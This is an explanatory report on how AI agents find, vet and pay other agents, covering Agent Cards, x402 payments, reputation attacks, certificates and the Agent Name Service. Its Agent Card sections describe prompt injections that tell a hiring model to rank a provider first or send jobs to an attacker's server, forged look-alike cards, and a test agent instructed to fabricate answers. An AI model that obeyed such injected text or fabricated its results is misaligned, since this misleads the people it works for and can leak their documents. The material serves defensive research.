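# Trust and reputation systems for AI agents that discover and hire other agents

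## How one AI agent finds and hires another, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It searches, runs other software, sends messages and, increasingly, spends money. An agent that lacks a skill can find another agent that offers it, send it the job and pay for the result, often with no person approving the choice. Trust and reputation systems help the buying agent judge whether the selling agent will do what it promises. They include identity certificates, directories, app store approval, customer ratings and technical checks on the software a seller runs. Most of them are older than AI agents and were designed for human buyers.

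A hiring agent looks for, chooses and pays a provider agent, which offers a service. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and can change its software.

### One job from start to finish

Suppose a traveller asks an AI travel agent to arrange a trip that requires a visa. The travel agent can book flights but has little information on consular rules, so it looks for another agent to check her papers before she submits them. It queries a registry, which is a directory of agents, and gets back a dozen candidates. For each one it fetches an Agent Card, a machine-readable file in which the operator states the agent's name, skills and internet address. The travel agent's language model reads the cards, perhaps alongside some ratings, and picks a provider that charges two dollars. The travel agent sends the provider the application form, a bank statement and a scan of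 the passport. It pays the provider, which replies a minute later that the papers are in order.

Weeks may pass before anyone learns whether that answer was right. If the provider overlooked an expired document, the traveller finds out at the consulate. If the provider's operator kept the passport scan and sold it, she may never find out. Either outcome would hurt her more than losing the two dollars, and a refund would not undo the sale of her scan.

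Three protocols, or shared rules for exchanging messages, cover most of these steps. A2A (Agent2Agent) governs how one agent describes itself to another, accepts a task and returns the result. MCP (Model Context Protocol) governs how an agent finds and uses a tool, such as a database or a file system. x402 lets a program pay for something on the web as part of the request for it. More than 100 technology companies support A2A, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026). A common standard is appealing partly because it reduces the work of connecting agents to tools. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains this for MCP, which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Ten agents and twenty tools could need 200 custom connections without a standard, but only 30 adaptations with one.

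The least familiar step is payment, which *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. When the travel agent requests the service, the provider's server replies with its terms and the web's long-unused status code 402, "Payment Required". The travel agent signs an authorisation to transfer a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. An intermediary called the facilitator then submits the authorisation to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and pays the ledger's transaction fee. Card networks are poorly suited to very small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents, so the fee on a ten-cent query would be about three times the price of the query.

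For larger jobs, a program on the blockchain can hold the money in escrow until an evaluator approves the work. In *SoK*, a survey of agent-commerce systems, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) divide such a job into discovery, negotiation, execution, verification, settlement and dispute, and argue that every stage can work correctly while the job as a whole fails. They tested an unmodified escrow contract on simple document-processing tasks, each with one right answer. When a designated evaluator's approval was enough to release the money, the contract paid for all 12 submissions that broke the agreed requirement and only eight of the 16 that met it. When the contract checked the output itself, and the provider could trigger the check, it paid for none of the 12 and all of the 16. The researchers built these cases to provoke failure, so the figures don't show how often it happens in trade.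 The fix also requires an answer that a machine can check. Whether a set of visa papers will satisfy a consular officer is a matter of judgement, so the travel agent would still have to rely on somebody's opinion.

### How much of this already happens

AI agents already hire other agents. Virtuals Protocol runs a marketplace on the Base blockchain, where a buyer's payment goes into escrow before work starts. Its search index covers each agent's description, job offerings, success rate, ratings and number of distinct buyers, according to *Virtuals Protocol*, a customer story by Google Cloud, which supplies the search technology. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a rival marketplace, OKX AI, on 30 June 2026, after a private trial with fifty early service firms, as Ramesh (2026) reported in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*. According to The Block's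 *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), builders list agents and prices there, agents post work, and payment goes through escrow for complex jobs and per call for standard ones. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* lists, among the first services, a security check that an agent can buy before it sends money to an unfamiliar crypto wallet.

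The volume is much harder to establish. RNWY, a vendor of trust scores for agents, had indexed 3.23 million Virtuals jobs by March 2026, with 27,441 wallet addresses hiring and 2,091 providing. BlockEden.xyz (2026), another vendor, gives 1.77 million completed jobs by late February. The totals measure different things because RNWY counts jobs when they are created. BlockEden.xyz also asks whether the activity reflects real demand, and treats the escrow rule as some evidence that it does, since buyers must put up money first. That evidence is weak if one operator controls both buyer and seller, because the money returns to that operator.

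Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days to 23 June 2026. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money went round a provably closed loop. Another 64% stayed within a cluster of wallets linked by signs such as a shared source of funds. In one cluster, a single funder put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. The wallets made 31.6 million payments to one hub, which sent 98% of its takings back to the funder. Ling and colleagues leave open whether a cluster like this is deliberate padding or a platform's internal bookkeeping, but either way it is poor evidence of independent customers. They can only place independent trade somewhere between $188,000, the sum that demonstrably reached a service in the public catalogue, and $20.3 million.

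Even the raw totals differ. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites about 130 million x402 transactions on all blockchains by May 2026, with monthly volume down from a peak in late 2025, while Zhang and colleagues cite more than 160 million in the year before June. The ledger doesn't mark transfers as x402, so each analyst has to infer which ones are. Jin and colleagues counted 11.6 million payments on Base in 30 days to early August, averaging 5.5 cents. They matched payer, recipient and amount, which does not reveal whether one operator owned both wallets. x402 is also an imperfect proxy for hiring, because many of its payments buy data or computing from an ordinary web service, and hiring an agent under a company contract leaves no record on a public ledger. The trade exists and most of its payments are tiny, but there is reason to doubt any single figure for its size.

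### Five ways the choice can fail

The travel agent might hire an impersonator, a provider that pretends to be another agent or organisation. The impersonator's Agent Card might carry the name of a well-known visa firm but the address of a thief's server.

Capability misrepresentation can occur even when a provider is honest about its identity. The visa firm is who it claims to be, but its agent does not know this year's rules, or it runs a cheaper language model than the one it advertises. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) remark that it is not uncommon for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim. Sun and colleagues point out that registration can confirm who a provider is without showing that it can do the job. They ask for capability claims to be supported by evidence that the agent now in service achieves the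 advertised performance on a stated kind of task.

In a Sybil attack, one controller creates many identities to gain influence. The operator of a poor visa checker might create 500 fake customers and have each post a glowing review. Requiring proof of payment with every review adds little to the cost of the attack. Ling and colleagues estimate that reproducing all 136.7 million payments they counted would cost about $356,000 in transaction fees, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid even those fees.

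Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one. For example, after complaints about leaked passports, an operator can close its agent's listing and open another the same afternoon, with no complaints attached.

An operator can earn good ratings or pass a store's inspection with a careful version of an agent's software, then exploit that record by switching to a worse version. The agent's owner can also change. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an agent's identity is a transferable token under ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering and rating agents on blockchains. A buyer can acquire that identity along with the reputation someone else earned.

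These failures can occur together. A whitewashed provider with an empty record has an obvious use for Sybil reviews.

### What is different from hiring a firm

A traveller who hires a visa consultant usually deals with a business that has an address, a bank account and something to lose in court. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) studies what happens when a provider has none of these and its operator can switch identities at little cost. The model compares the payoffs from honesty and cheating in one period, when customers entrust a provider with value *v*. An honest provider earns a fee *f* on each dollar and spends *c* on doing the work well, so it keeps *fv* − *c*. A cheat takes a share *θ* of what it holds and pays *κ* to start again, so it keeps *θv* − *κ*.

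In an invented example, a provider entrusted with $10,000 can earn a 5% fee, or steal 60% of the money and restart for $20. Cheating brings in $5,980, and honesty at most $500. The provider has a reason to stay honest only if the future business it would lose is worth more than the difference, and the value of that business depends on how quickly a newcomer can win customers. A better reputation raises both the future income from honesty and *v*, the amount available to steal today, so it does not necessarily make cheating less attractive. Gatta and colleagues do not claim that every agent is in this position. An identity is harder to abandon when a marketplace demands business credentials or customers can sue the operator. The problem is greatest in open registries, where anyone can register. Zhang and colleagues report more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October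 2026, but that figure is a poor guide to how many separate businesses are behind them.

An operator can also switch the program behind an agent's internet address in seconds, between one request and the next, while the agent's name, Agent Card and ratings stay the same. A consultancy would need weeks to replace its experienced staff with novices, and clients might notice.

The travel agent's choice of provider can also be manipulated, because the agent decides by running a language model over text, much of which the sellers wrote. A seller's card can exaggerate, as any advertisement can, but it can also contain a prompt injection, a passage that the model may treat as an instruction, such as an order to rank this provider first. Sun and colleagues stress that secure payment doesn't protect against this, because a signed authorisation shows that the travel agent agreed to pay, not whether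 the seller's wording swayed that decision.

### Signatures, and the evidence a hiring agent can have

Much of the evidence about an agent depends on digital signatures. An operator generates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). It can use the private key to compute a signature for any file, and anyone with the public key can check that signature. The check fails if even one character of the file has changed. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so a valid signature shows that a holder of the private key signed exactly this file. It does not show who that holder is or whether the file's contents are true. A thief, like a visa firm, can generate a key pair and validly sign a card containing false claims. To link a key to a name, the travel agent needs further evidence, such as a certificate, in which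 a recognised authority signs a statement that the key belongs to that name.

Before it sends the passport scan, the travel agent might have any of the following to go on:

- A proven name: the provider shows that it holds the key belonging to a particular company or web address.
- Approval by a gatekeeper, such as a store or registry that inspected the agent before or after listing it.
- A record of past work, which may consist of ratings, completed jobs, payments or complaints.
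- A test or an attestation. The travel agent could send a sample application with a planted error and see whether the provider catches it. An attestation is signed evidence about a fact, such as which software a machine is running.
- Money at stake, for example a deposit that the provider forfeits if it cheats, or a fee that stays in escrow until the work passes.

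## Agent Cards: when an agent describes itself

The travel agent's first evidence about a visa checker is the checker's own Agent Card, which its operator can change at any time. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares an Agent Card to a business card, since anyone can print one with the word "doctor" on it. A hiring agent still needs the card because it gives the address for sending the job and is often the only description of what the provider does.

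### What a card contains

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every provider's server to make an Agent Card available. The card is a JSON file, which is plain text organized into labelled fields. By convention, the operator publishes it at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on the agent's own domain. A hiring agent can fetch the card from there or find it through a registry, or the hiring agent's operator can supply it in advance.

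Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields, eight of them required. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts four fields that hold free text that the hiring agent's language model reads.

| Field | Required | Content | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| name | yes | the agent's name | yes |
| description | yes | what the agent does | yes |
| skills | yes | a list of abilities, each with a name, description and tags, and sometimes sample requests | yes |
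| supportedInterfaces | yes | the addresses and message formats for sending work | no |
| version | yes | the agent's version number | no |
| capabilities | yes | technical features, such as sending partial results | no |
| defaultInputModes | yes | types of file the agent accepts | no |
| defaultOutputModes | yes | types of file it returns | no |
| provider | no | the organisation behind the agent and its website | yes |
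| securitySchemes | no | the login methods the agent supports | no |
| securityRequirements | no | the login a client must use | no |
| signatures | no | digital signatures over the card | no |
| documentationUrl | no | a link to further documentation | no |
| iconUrl | no | a link to an icon | no |

Operators list their claims about what an agent is good at under "skills", not "capabilities". The specification loosely defines skills as behaviours the agent is likely to succeed at. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for the Agentic AI Foundation, points out that the protocol doesn't define what any given skill means. Two visa checkers can both list "document review" even if one compares dates against the current rules and the other only looks for blank boxes. A language model therefore has to match jobs to providers, or the hiring agent's operator has to write a routing table by hand.

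### What a signature proves

Signing a card is optional. To sign one, the operator leaves out the signatures field and puts the rest into a canonical form, with a fixed order and spacing, so that the same card always produces the same string. The operator signs that string with a private key, then adds the signature and a short header that identifies the key to the card. The header may also contain a web address where anyone can download the public key. To check the card, a hiring agent gets the public key from that address or from its own list of trusted keys, rebuilds the canonical form and tests the signature against it.

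A card can have several signatures. According to its *Card signing* documentation, AG2, a framework for building agents, accepts a card if at least one signature is valid, so an operator can sign with both an old and a new key while customers switch over. AG2 also checks cards that come from a registry or a saved copy, where someone other than the operator might have altered them.

The protection depends on where the travel agent got the public key. Suppose a thief copies a well-known visa firm's card and changes the address to that of the thief's server. If the travel agent already holds the firm's public key, the signature check fails. If it downloads whatever key the card's header links to, the thief can sign the altered card with a new key and link to that key in the header. The check then passes, but it shows only that the card was signed with the thief's key.

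The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* presents signed cards as a feature for "cryptographic identity verification". It is safer to follow Ghumare, who says that a signature protects the card against alteration, but that the hiring agent must decide separately whether the organisation behind the key deserves the job.

Even a signature from a known firm does not verify the card's claims, and it stays valid if the firm later replaces the agent's software. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues add that a correctly signed card can contain text meant to manipulate the model that reads it.

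Some systems discard the signature before the hiring agent can use it. Google Cloud's *AgentCard*, the reference page for a shortened version of the card, lists only the name, description, interfaces, version and skills. An agent that receives this version can't check a signature or read a provider field.

Without a signature or other proof of origin, a copied card is hard to tell from the original. Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol*, listed forged cards at malicious domains among the protocol's threats in the month the protocol was released. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, tested whether language models could identify the genuine card by reading. They had a model write a card for an invented service and ten copies, each with one detail changed, such as a look-alike letter in the name, a different host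 in the address or a higher version number. Another model then had to choose one card for the job. With 100 sets of cards in each of travel, health care and finance, five models missed the original 82% to 83% of the time on average.

The models' 82% failure rate was slightly better than chance, since picking at random would miss the original card about nine times in ten. In a separate test, the failure rate rose from 76% with three copies to 95% with seven, where picking at random would give 75% and 88%. Much of that rise comes from having more wrong answers to pick. Most kinds of copy also kept the original address, so a model that chose one of them would still have sent the job to the right server. The 82% is therefore a poor estimate of how often impersonators would steal work, but it does show how little a model can establish about a card's origin from the text.

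### How wording changes the choice

An operator can also win jobs by rewriting a card without forging anything. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, adapted the selection step of a sample A2A system so that a language model chose among several cards. They gave 106 requests to book flights to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and added a second flight-booking card that differed from the first in one respect.

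When one card's name was three times as long as the other's but meant the same thing, the models chose the shorter name 96.7% of the time. A longer description helped, however. A card that repeated the same description three times won 89.6% of the choices, and the rest went to a general coordinating agent. When two descriptions were similar in length but one was positive in tone and the other negative, the models chose the positive one about 98% of the time. Few sellers would publish the negative version, so that comparison is unrealistic. When the two were closer in tone, the more positive description still won 84% of the time on average.

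The result for the repeated description is the most telling of these because the extra text contained no new information. A visa checker's operator could apparently gain customers by pasting in its description two more times, without improving the service. But Qiao and colleagues tested only one kind of job, on two models that are old by the standards of late 2026, and they do not say whether they varied the order of the cards. The models also saw only the cards, whereas an AI buyer in a marketplace may see prices and ratings too.

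A card can contain a prompt injection as well as flattering claims. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates the problem in systems that insert the card directly into the prompt of the hiring agent's model without firmly separating it from the rest of the text. Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar studied the same weakness in *Agent card poisoning* (2026). According to a summary by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, manipulated cards in the study's controlled testbed could redirect hiring agents to addresses under the attacker's control. If the traveller's job were redirected, the attacker would also receive her passport scan.

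### What 310 public cards looked like

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched the public web for manipulated cards. They requested the standard card file from 36.1 million registered domains taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 310 unique valid cards, about one for every 116,000 domains.

This is a low count for a protocol with more than 100 corporate supporters, but it doesn't measure how many agents use A2A. The probe could not reach cards inside company networks, and it probably missed many agents on subdomains, where the specification's sample card places its agent. It may also have excluded older cards, because the researchers accepted only files with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires. One of those fields, supportedInterfaces, replaced an earlier address field in that version.

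Two annotators read all 310 cards independently and labelled each one benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.804 out of a maximum of 1. All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussion, the annotators settled on 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The researchers' example of real-world manipulation is a card for Einstein, a cryptocurrency analysis agent. Along with claims about its accuracy and range of features, the description included a statement that Einstein should come first in any recommendation of such tools. A human reader would probably take this for advertising, but it is more troubling in a file that language models read to make recommendations.

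Drawing partly on these cards, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues sorted the possible manipulations into ten types, in three groups:

- Manipulating selection: instructions to the hiring agent's model, inflated claims that push a provider up the ranking, and text that tries to obtain a favourable verdict from an automated checker.
- Misrepresenting capabilities: misleading skills, skills that look harmless singly but give too much access in combination, and skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as cryptocurrency transfers by a weather agent.
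- Evading detection: look-alike or hidden characters, harmful text buried in a mass of harmless text, misleading addresses, and missing or contradictory fields.

Eight of the ten types apply directly to MCP tool descriptions, and stores of written agent skills, such as ClawHub, face a similar problem.

The annotators found only one malicious card in 310, which is mildly reassuring, but they judged the text alone and did not hire any of the agents. They would have had no reason to mark down a visa checker whose card was modest and well written but whose operator sold passport scans. Some of the 27 suspicious cards may belong to honest businesses with boastful descriptions. Only 28 cards fell into the two worse categories, so any estimate of how well a checker finds such cards is rough.

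### Screening cards before the hiring agent reads them

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a checker, SECCARD, which examines a card before the hiring agent's model sees it. It first rejects files that lack a required field. It then applies fixed rules to search for seven groups of warning signs, including commands, superlatives, hidden characters, suspicious addresses and skills that don't match the description. Each sign adds to a score, and SECCARD labels the card malicious at 8 or more, suspicious at 3 to 7 and benign below 3. Because no language model runs the rules, persuasive text in a card can't change how they are applied, but they also can't take a sentence's meaning into account.

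For that, SECCARD uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads the fields most likely to influence a hiring decision and returns one of the same three verdicts. It runs separately from the hiring agent, with no tools and no memory, so a card that manipulates the judge can corrupt its verdict but can't make it send money or disclose files. The judge reads at most 6 kilobytes, which is enough to read more than 95% of the cards in the scan in full. If a card is longer, the hiring agent should read only the part the judge has checked.

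The published results cover only the judge, with nine different models serving as the judge on three sets of cards. The first set was the 310 real cards, with suspicious and malicious combined as "untrusted". The second set contained 60 benign cards from the scan as controls, plus 600 attacks made by altering each of those cards in ten ways, one for each type of manipulation. The third set contained 260 synthetic cards generated with Claude Sonnet 4.6, all containing attacks.

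| Judge | Real cards: untrusted caught | Real cards: benign wrongly flagged | Altered cards: attacks caught | Unaltered controls wrongly flagged | Synthetic cards: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
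| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 | 100.0% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

The choice of judge makes a large difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 caught every untrusted real card, but they also flagged nearly half of the benign ones, which would make them useless as automatic gatekeepers. GPT-5.5 had the best overall record. Its 1.7% false-positive rate on the controls is imprecise because it represents one card out of 60. It wrongly flagged 5.0% of the 282 benign cards from which those 60 came.

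Scoring was stricter on the altered and synthetic sets, where calling a malicious card "suspicious" counted as a miss. This explains only part of Mistral Nemo's collapse, because the model caught just 40% of the altered cards with the "suspicious" label, where either warning counted as a success.

The judges generally caught outright instructions more often than inflated claims. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught all of the instructions and 86% of the inflated claims. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 97% and 57%, and GPT-5.4-mini caught 97% and 31%. A likely reason is that a command to the reader is out of place in any product description, whereas a claim of 95% accuracy might be true.

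These tests probably overstate how well the judges detect attacks. The same researchers defined the attack types, produced the attack cards and designed the checker. A real attacker could keep rewriting a card until a commonly used judge let it through, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave such adaptive attackers to future research. They also measured only whether a judge flagged each card, not whether the card would have fooled a working hiring agent.

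### How often an alarm is right

GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of the 310 real cards. It was right about 25 of them and wrong about 14, so about 64% of its alarms were correct. That percentage would change in a market with fewer untrusted cards, even if the judge performed exactly as well. Let *p* be the share of cards that are untrusted, *r* the share of those that the judge catches, and *f* the share of benign cards that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are right is

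*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the scan, *p* was 9%. If it were 1%, 100 out of 10,000 cards would be untrusted. A judge with GPT-5.5's record would catch about 89 of them and wrongly flag about 495 of the 9,900 benign cards, so only about 15% of its 584 alarms would be right. If one card in a thousand were untrusted, that share would drop below 2%.

A judge that rarely flags honest providers gives more reliable alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrongly flagged only two of the 282 benign cards, and if 1% of cards were untrusted, about 54% of its alarms would be right. But that estimate is uncertain because it rests on only two false alarms, and the model missed nearly a third of the attacks in the altered set.

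The harm from a false alarm depends on who acts on it. The travel agent has a dozen candidates, so it loses little by dropping an honest visa checker and hiring the next one. The checker's operator loses a customer, and could lose most of its customers if many hiring agents used the same judge and rejected the same card. In the 1% case, a registry that removed providers after a single alarm would be wrong more than five times out of six, so it would need a second check before removing them.

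A pass is more informative at these rates. If 1% of cards were untrusted and GPT-5.5 screened them, only about 0.1% of those that passed would be untrusted. This assumes the travel agent sees a random sample of cards, which may not be true. One operator can publish hundreds of cards and write them to match popular requests, so untrusted cards could be far more common on a shortlist of visa checkers than on the web as a whole.

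### When the card is clean and the agent is not

All of this screening checks the text for signs of dishonesty, but a competent liar may leave none. Li and colleagues tested this by placing one dishonest agent in a system built from official A2A sample code. The agent's card described an ordinary service, but its operator had instructed it to invent its answers and inflate every number. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in health care and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

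The researchers report a 100% success rate for this attack, because the system never recognised the dishonest agent. This is not very surprising, since the sample system didn't check any agent's behaviour against the claims on its card, so the attack had no defence to overcome. The instructions even required the dishonest agent to label its output as fabricated. The drop in scores is more useful, because it gives some idea of the damage that one bad provider can do in a system that trusts cards without checking them.

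Li and colleagues recommend cards with verifiable origins, attested capabilities and continued checks on whether an agent behaves as its card describes. In the visa example, knowing which firm signed the card would give the traveller somebody to pursue if the advice was wrong. The travel agent would need evidence from outside the card to find out beforehand whether the agent it describes can read a bank statement.

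## Web certificates and the Agent Name Service: proving who an agent belongs to

A signature on an Agent Card is useful only if the travel agent has reason to believe the key belongs to the visa firm. Websites have had the same problem since the 1990s, and browsers deal with it by checking certificates. The Agent Name Service (ANS), which became a Linux Foundation project in November 2026, extends that system to AI agents. It uses much of the same technology, so the failures of web certificates are a good guide to what ANS can and can't do.

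### How a website proves its name

When someone types visafirm.example into a browser, the Domain Name System (DNS) translates the name into the numerical address of a server. An attacker who can tamper with the connection may be able to send the browser to a different server. The browser therefore asks the server for a certificate issued by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks who controls a domain.

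1. The site's operator generates a key pair and sends the public key to a CA, along with the domain name.
2. The CA gives the operator a random string to publish on the site or in the domain's DNS records. Only someone in control of the domain should be able to do this.
3. The CA looks for the string. If it is there, the CA signs a certificate containing the domain name, the public key and an expiry date.
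4. When a browser connects, the server sends the certificate and uses the private key to sign part of the opening exchange. A thief who had copied the certificate without the private key would fail here.
5. The browser checks the CA's signature, the dates and the domain name.

A protocol called ACME automates the CA's check, so an operator can have a certificate within seconds.

The makers of browsers and operating systems decide which CAs to trust, and drop those that break the rules. Their lists include dozens of organisations, and nearly all of them can sign a certificate for any domain. A bank therefore has to worry about the security of CAs it has never dealt with.

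### DigiNotar and the public logs

In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (CA), and issued 531 false certificates. Somebody used one that covered Google's web addresses to intercept traffic between Gmail and users in Iran, and most browsers gave no warning because a trusted CA had signed it. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 IP addresses had received the certificate, nearly all in Iran.

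DigiNotar had discovered the break-in by July. It revoked the false certificates it could find, but missed the Google one and did not tell the public. The interception became known in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome showed the warning because it had a built-in list of the CAs Google used, and DigiNotar was not on it. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which was bankrupt by the end of September.

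Few other sites had their own browser to protect them, and a domain's owner had no general way to learn that a CA had signed a certificate in its name. To fix this, Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency, a system in which CAs submit certificates to public logs that anyone can search. Chrome has required it for all newly issued public certificates since 2018, and rejects those that lack signed proof of submission.

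The logs use a structure called a Merkle tree, which ANS also uses. The log's operator computes a hash of each certificate, a short fingerprint that changes if the certificate changes. It then hashes neighbouring fingerprints together in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single root hash is left. At each step,

parent = *H*(left, right),

where *H* is the hash function. The operator signs the root. To prove that a certificate is among *n* entries, it supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, about log₂ *n* hashes in all, and the checker recomputes the root. A log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or less than a kilobyte. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, so the operator can't quietly delete an entry.

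Certificate Transparency makes a false certificate hard to hide, though it does not stop a CA from signing one. In September 2015, Google found in the logs that the CA Symantec had issued an unauthorised certificate for google.com. Further investigation turned up many more improper certificates, and Chrome eventually stopped trusting Symantec's. Google caught the first certificate because it was watching the logs, so a small visa firm that never looks at them gets much less protection.

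### Valid certificates on dishonest sites

A log is less help against a criminal who registers a new domain, proves control of it, and uses it for phishing, which means imitating a real site to steal passwords. In March 2017, Vincent Lynch of The SSL Store, a certificate reseller, counted 15,270 certificates with "PayPal" in the name from Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA that issues free certificates automatically. From a sample, Lynch estimated that 96.7% of them were for phishing sites. Lynch's employer had an interest in embarrassing a free competitor, but anyone could check the names in the public logs.

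Let's Encrypt issued the certificates correctly in all of these cases, since each applicant controlled the domain on the certificate. The certificates also protected victims' passwords in transit to the thieves' sites. But many people took the padlock in the address bar as a sign that a site was honest. Google replaced the icon in Chrome in 2023, after a study in which only 11% of participants understood what it meant.

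CAs also sell extended-validation certificates, for which they check that a company legally exists and that the applicant represents it. In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll obtained one for "Stripe, Inc", a company Carroll had registered in Kentucky. The payments company Stripe is incorporated in Delaware, and American states keep separate company registers. Registering the company cost $100 and the certificate cost $77, and Carroll spent less than an hour on both. Safari then displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of the site's address, and other browsers displayed it beside the address.

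The CA later revoked Carroll's certificate, although everything in it was true. In 2019, Chrome and Firefox stopped showing company names in the address bar.

A hiring agent that checks certificates correctly can still make the same errors as the people in these stories. A valid certificate shows that the agent has reached a particular domain, or sometimes a particular company, but the agent needs other evidence to decide whether that is the company it wanted. The certificate also doesn't show whether the company is honest, so a visa firm with a valid one can still sell its customers' passport scans.

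### From a directory to a naming system

ANS began in May 2025 with a paper, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), and an internet draft of the same title by Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025). Both proposed a universal directory of agents. A name had up to six parts (protocol, agent, capability, provider, version and an optional label), as in `a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa`. A hiring agent would send the directory a name, perhaps with a filter for the capability it needed, and receive an address. OWASP, a software-security nonprofit, published a version of the design as *Agent Name Service (ANS) for Secure AI Agent Discovery v1.0*. It included zero-knowledge proofs, which would validate an agent's capabilities without revealing the data behind them.

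GoDaddy, the largest seller of domain names, took up the idea that autumn. In November 2025 it opened the programming interface of its implementation to outside developers (GoDaddy, 2025). A company press release carried by Zawya, *GoDaddy creates global trusted identity naming system for AI agents*, credits GoDaddy with founding ANS. This overstates GoDaddy's role, since the four people named on the May 2025 draft listed their affiliations as DistributedApps.ai, Amazon Web Services, Intuit and Cisco.

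*Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an April draft whose lead author works at GoDaddy, redesigns the service. It removes the capability and the provider's name from the agent's name, leaving only a version number and a domain. It also separates identity from search, so that competing services can build their own directories from ANS records.

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intended to host ANS, and launched the project on 10 November with a specification in seven documents. The Linux Foundation calls the specification formalized, but the project's own website, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, describes the documents as drafts under active development. Rudra (2026) points out in *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation* that the earlier internet drafts also lack formal standing at the IETF,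 the internet's main standards body.

Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) is one of the more detailed summaries of the November documents. AI agents write this French site's articles, and no human reads them before publication, so the finer details deserve some caution. According to the article, several parts of the April draft have become optional or been postponed.

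| | May 2025 draft | April 2026 draft | November 2026 specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's name | protocol, agent, capability, provider, version, optional label | version and domain | version and domain |
| Check at registration | identity, under the registry's own policies | control of the domain | control of the domain |
| Certificates | one for the agent | one for the domain and one for the version | version certificate optional |
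| Finding an agent | query to the ANS directory | DNS records and independent search services | DNS records, mostly in the format of a separate project, DNS-AID |
| Public log | none | yes | yes |
| Company identifier | none beyond the provider's name | optional Legal Entity Identifier | Legal Entity Identifier postponed |

### Registering a visa checker

Suppose the visa firm owns visafirm.example and wants to register version 1.0.0 of its checker at check.visafirm.example. The ANS name will be `ans://v1.0.0.check.visafirm.example`. Under the April draft, which describes the procedure in most detail, the firm applies to a registration authority with the domain, the version number, at least one address where the agent accepts work, and a public key. The firm can also include the contents of its Agent Card.

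The registration authority uses ACME to check that the firm controls the domain, as a web CA would. The firm then receives up to two certificates. The server certificate is an ordinary web certificate for check.visafirm.example and stays the same when the software changes. The identity certificate covers the full ANS name, including the version.

Public CAs can't issue the identity certificate, because industry rules forbid names of that form in the certificates browsers trust. A private CA has to issue it, and a hiring agent can check it only if the hiring agent's operator has chosen to trust that CA. Web users don't have to make this choice, because computers come with a list of trusted CAs. The November specification makes the identity certificate optional, which should make ANS easier to adopt, but an agent without one has no certificate for its particular version.

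Next, the registration authority signs a record of the registration and adds it to the transparency log, where nobody can alter it unnoticed. The record includes the fingerprints of the certificates and the method of checking the domain. Finally, the firm publishes DNS records that show where to find the agent and its log entry.

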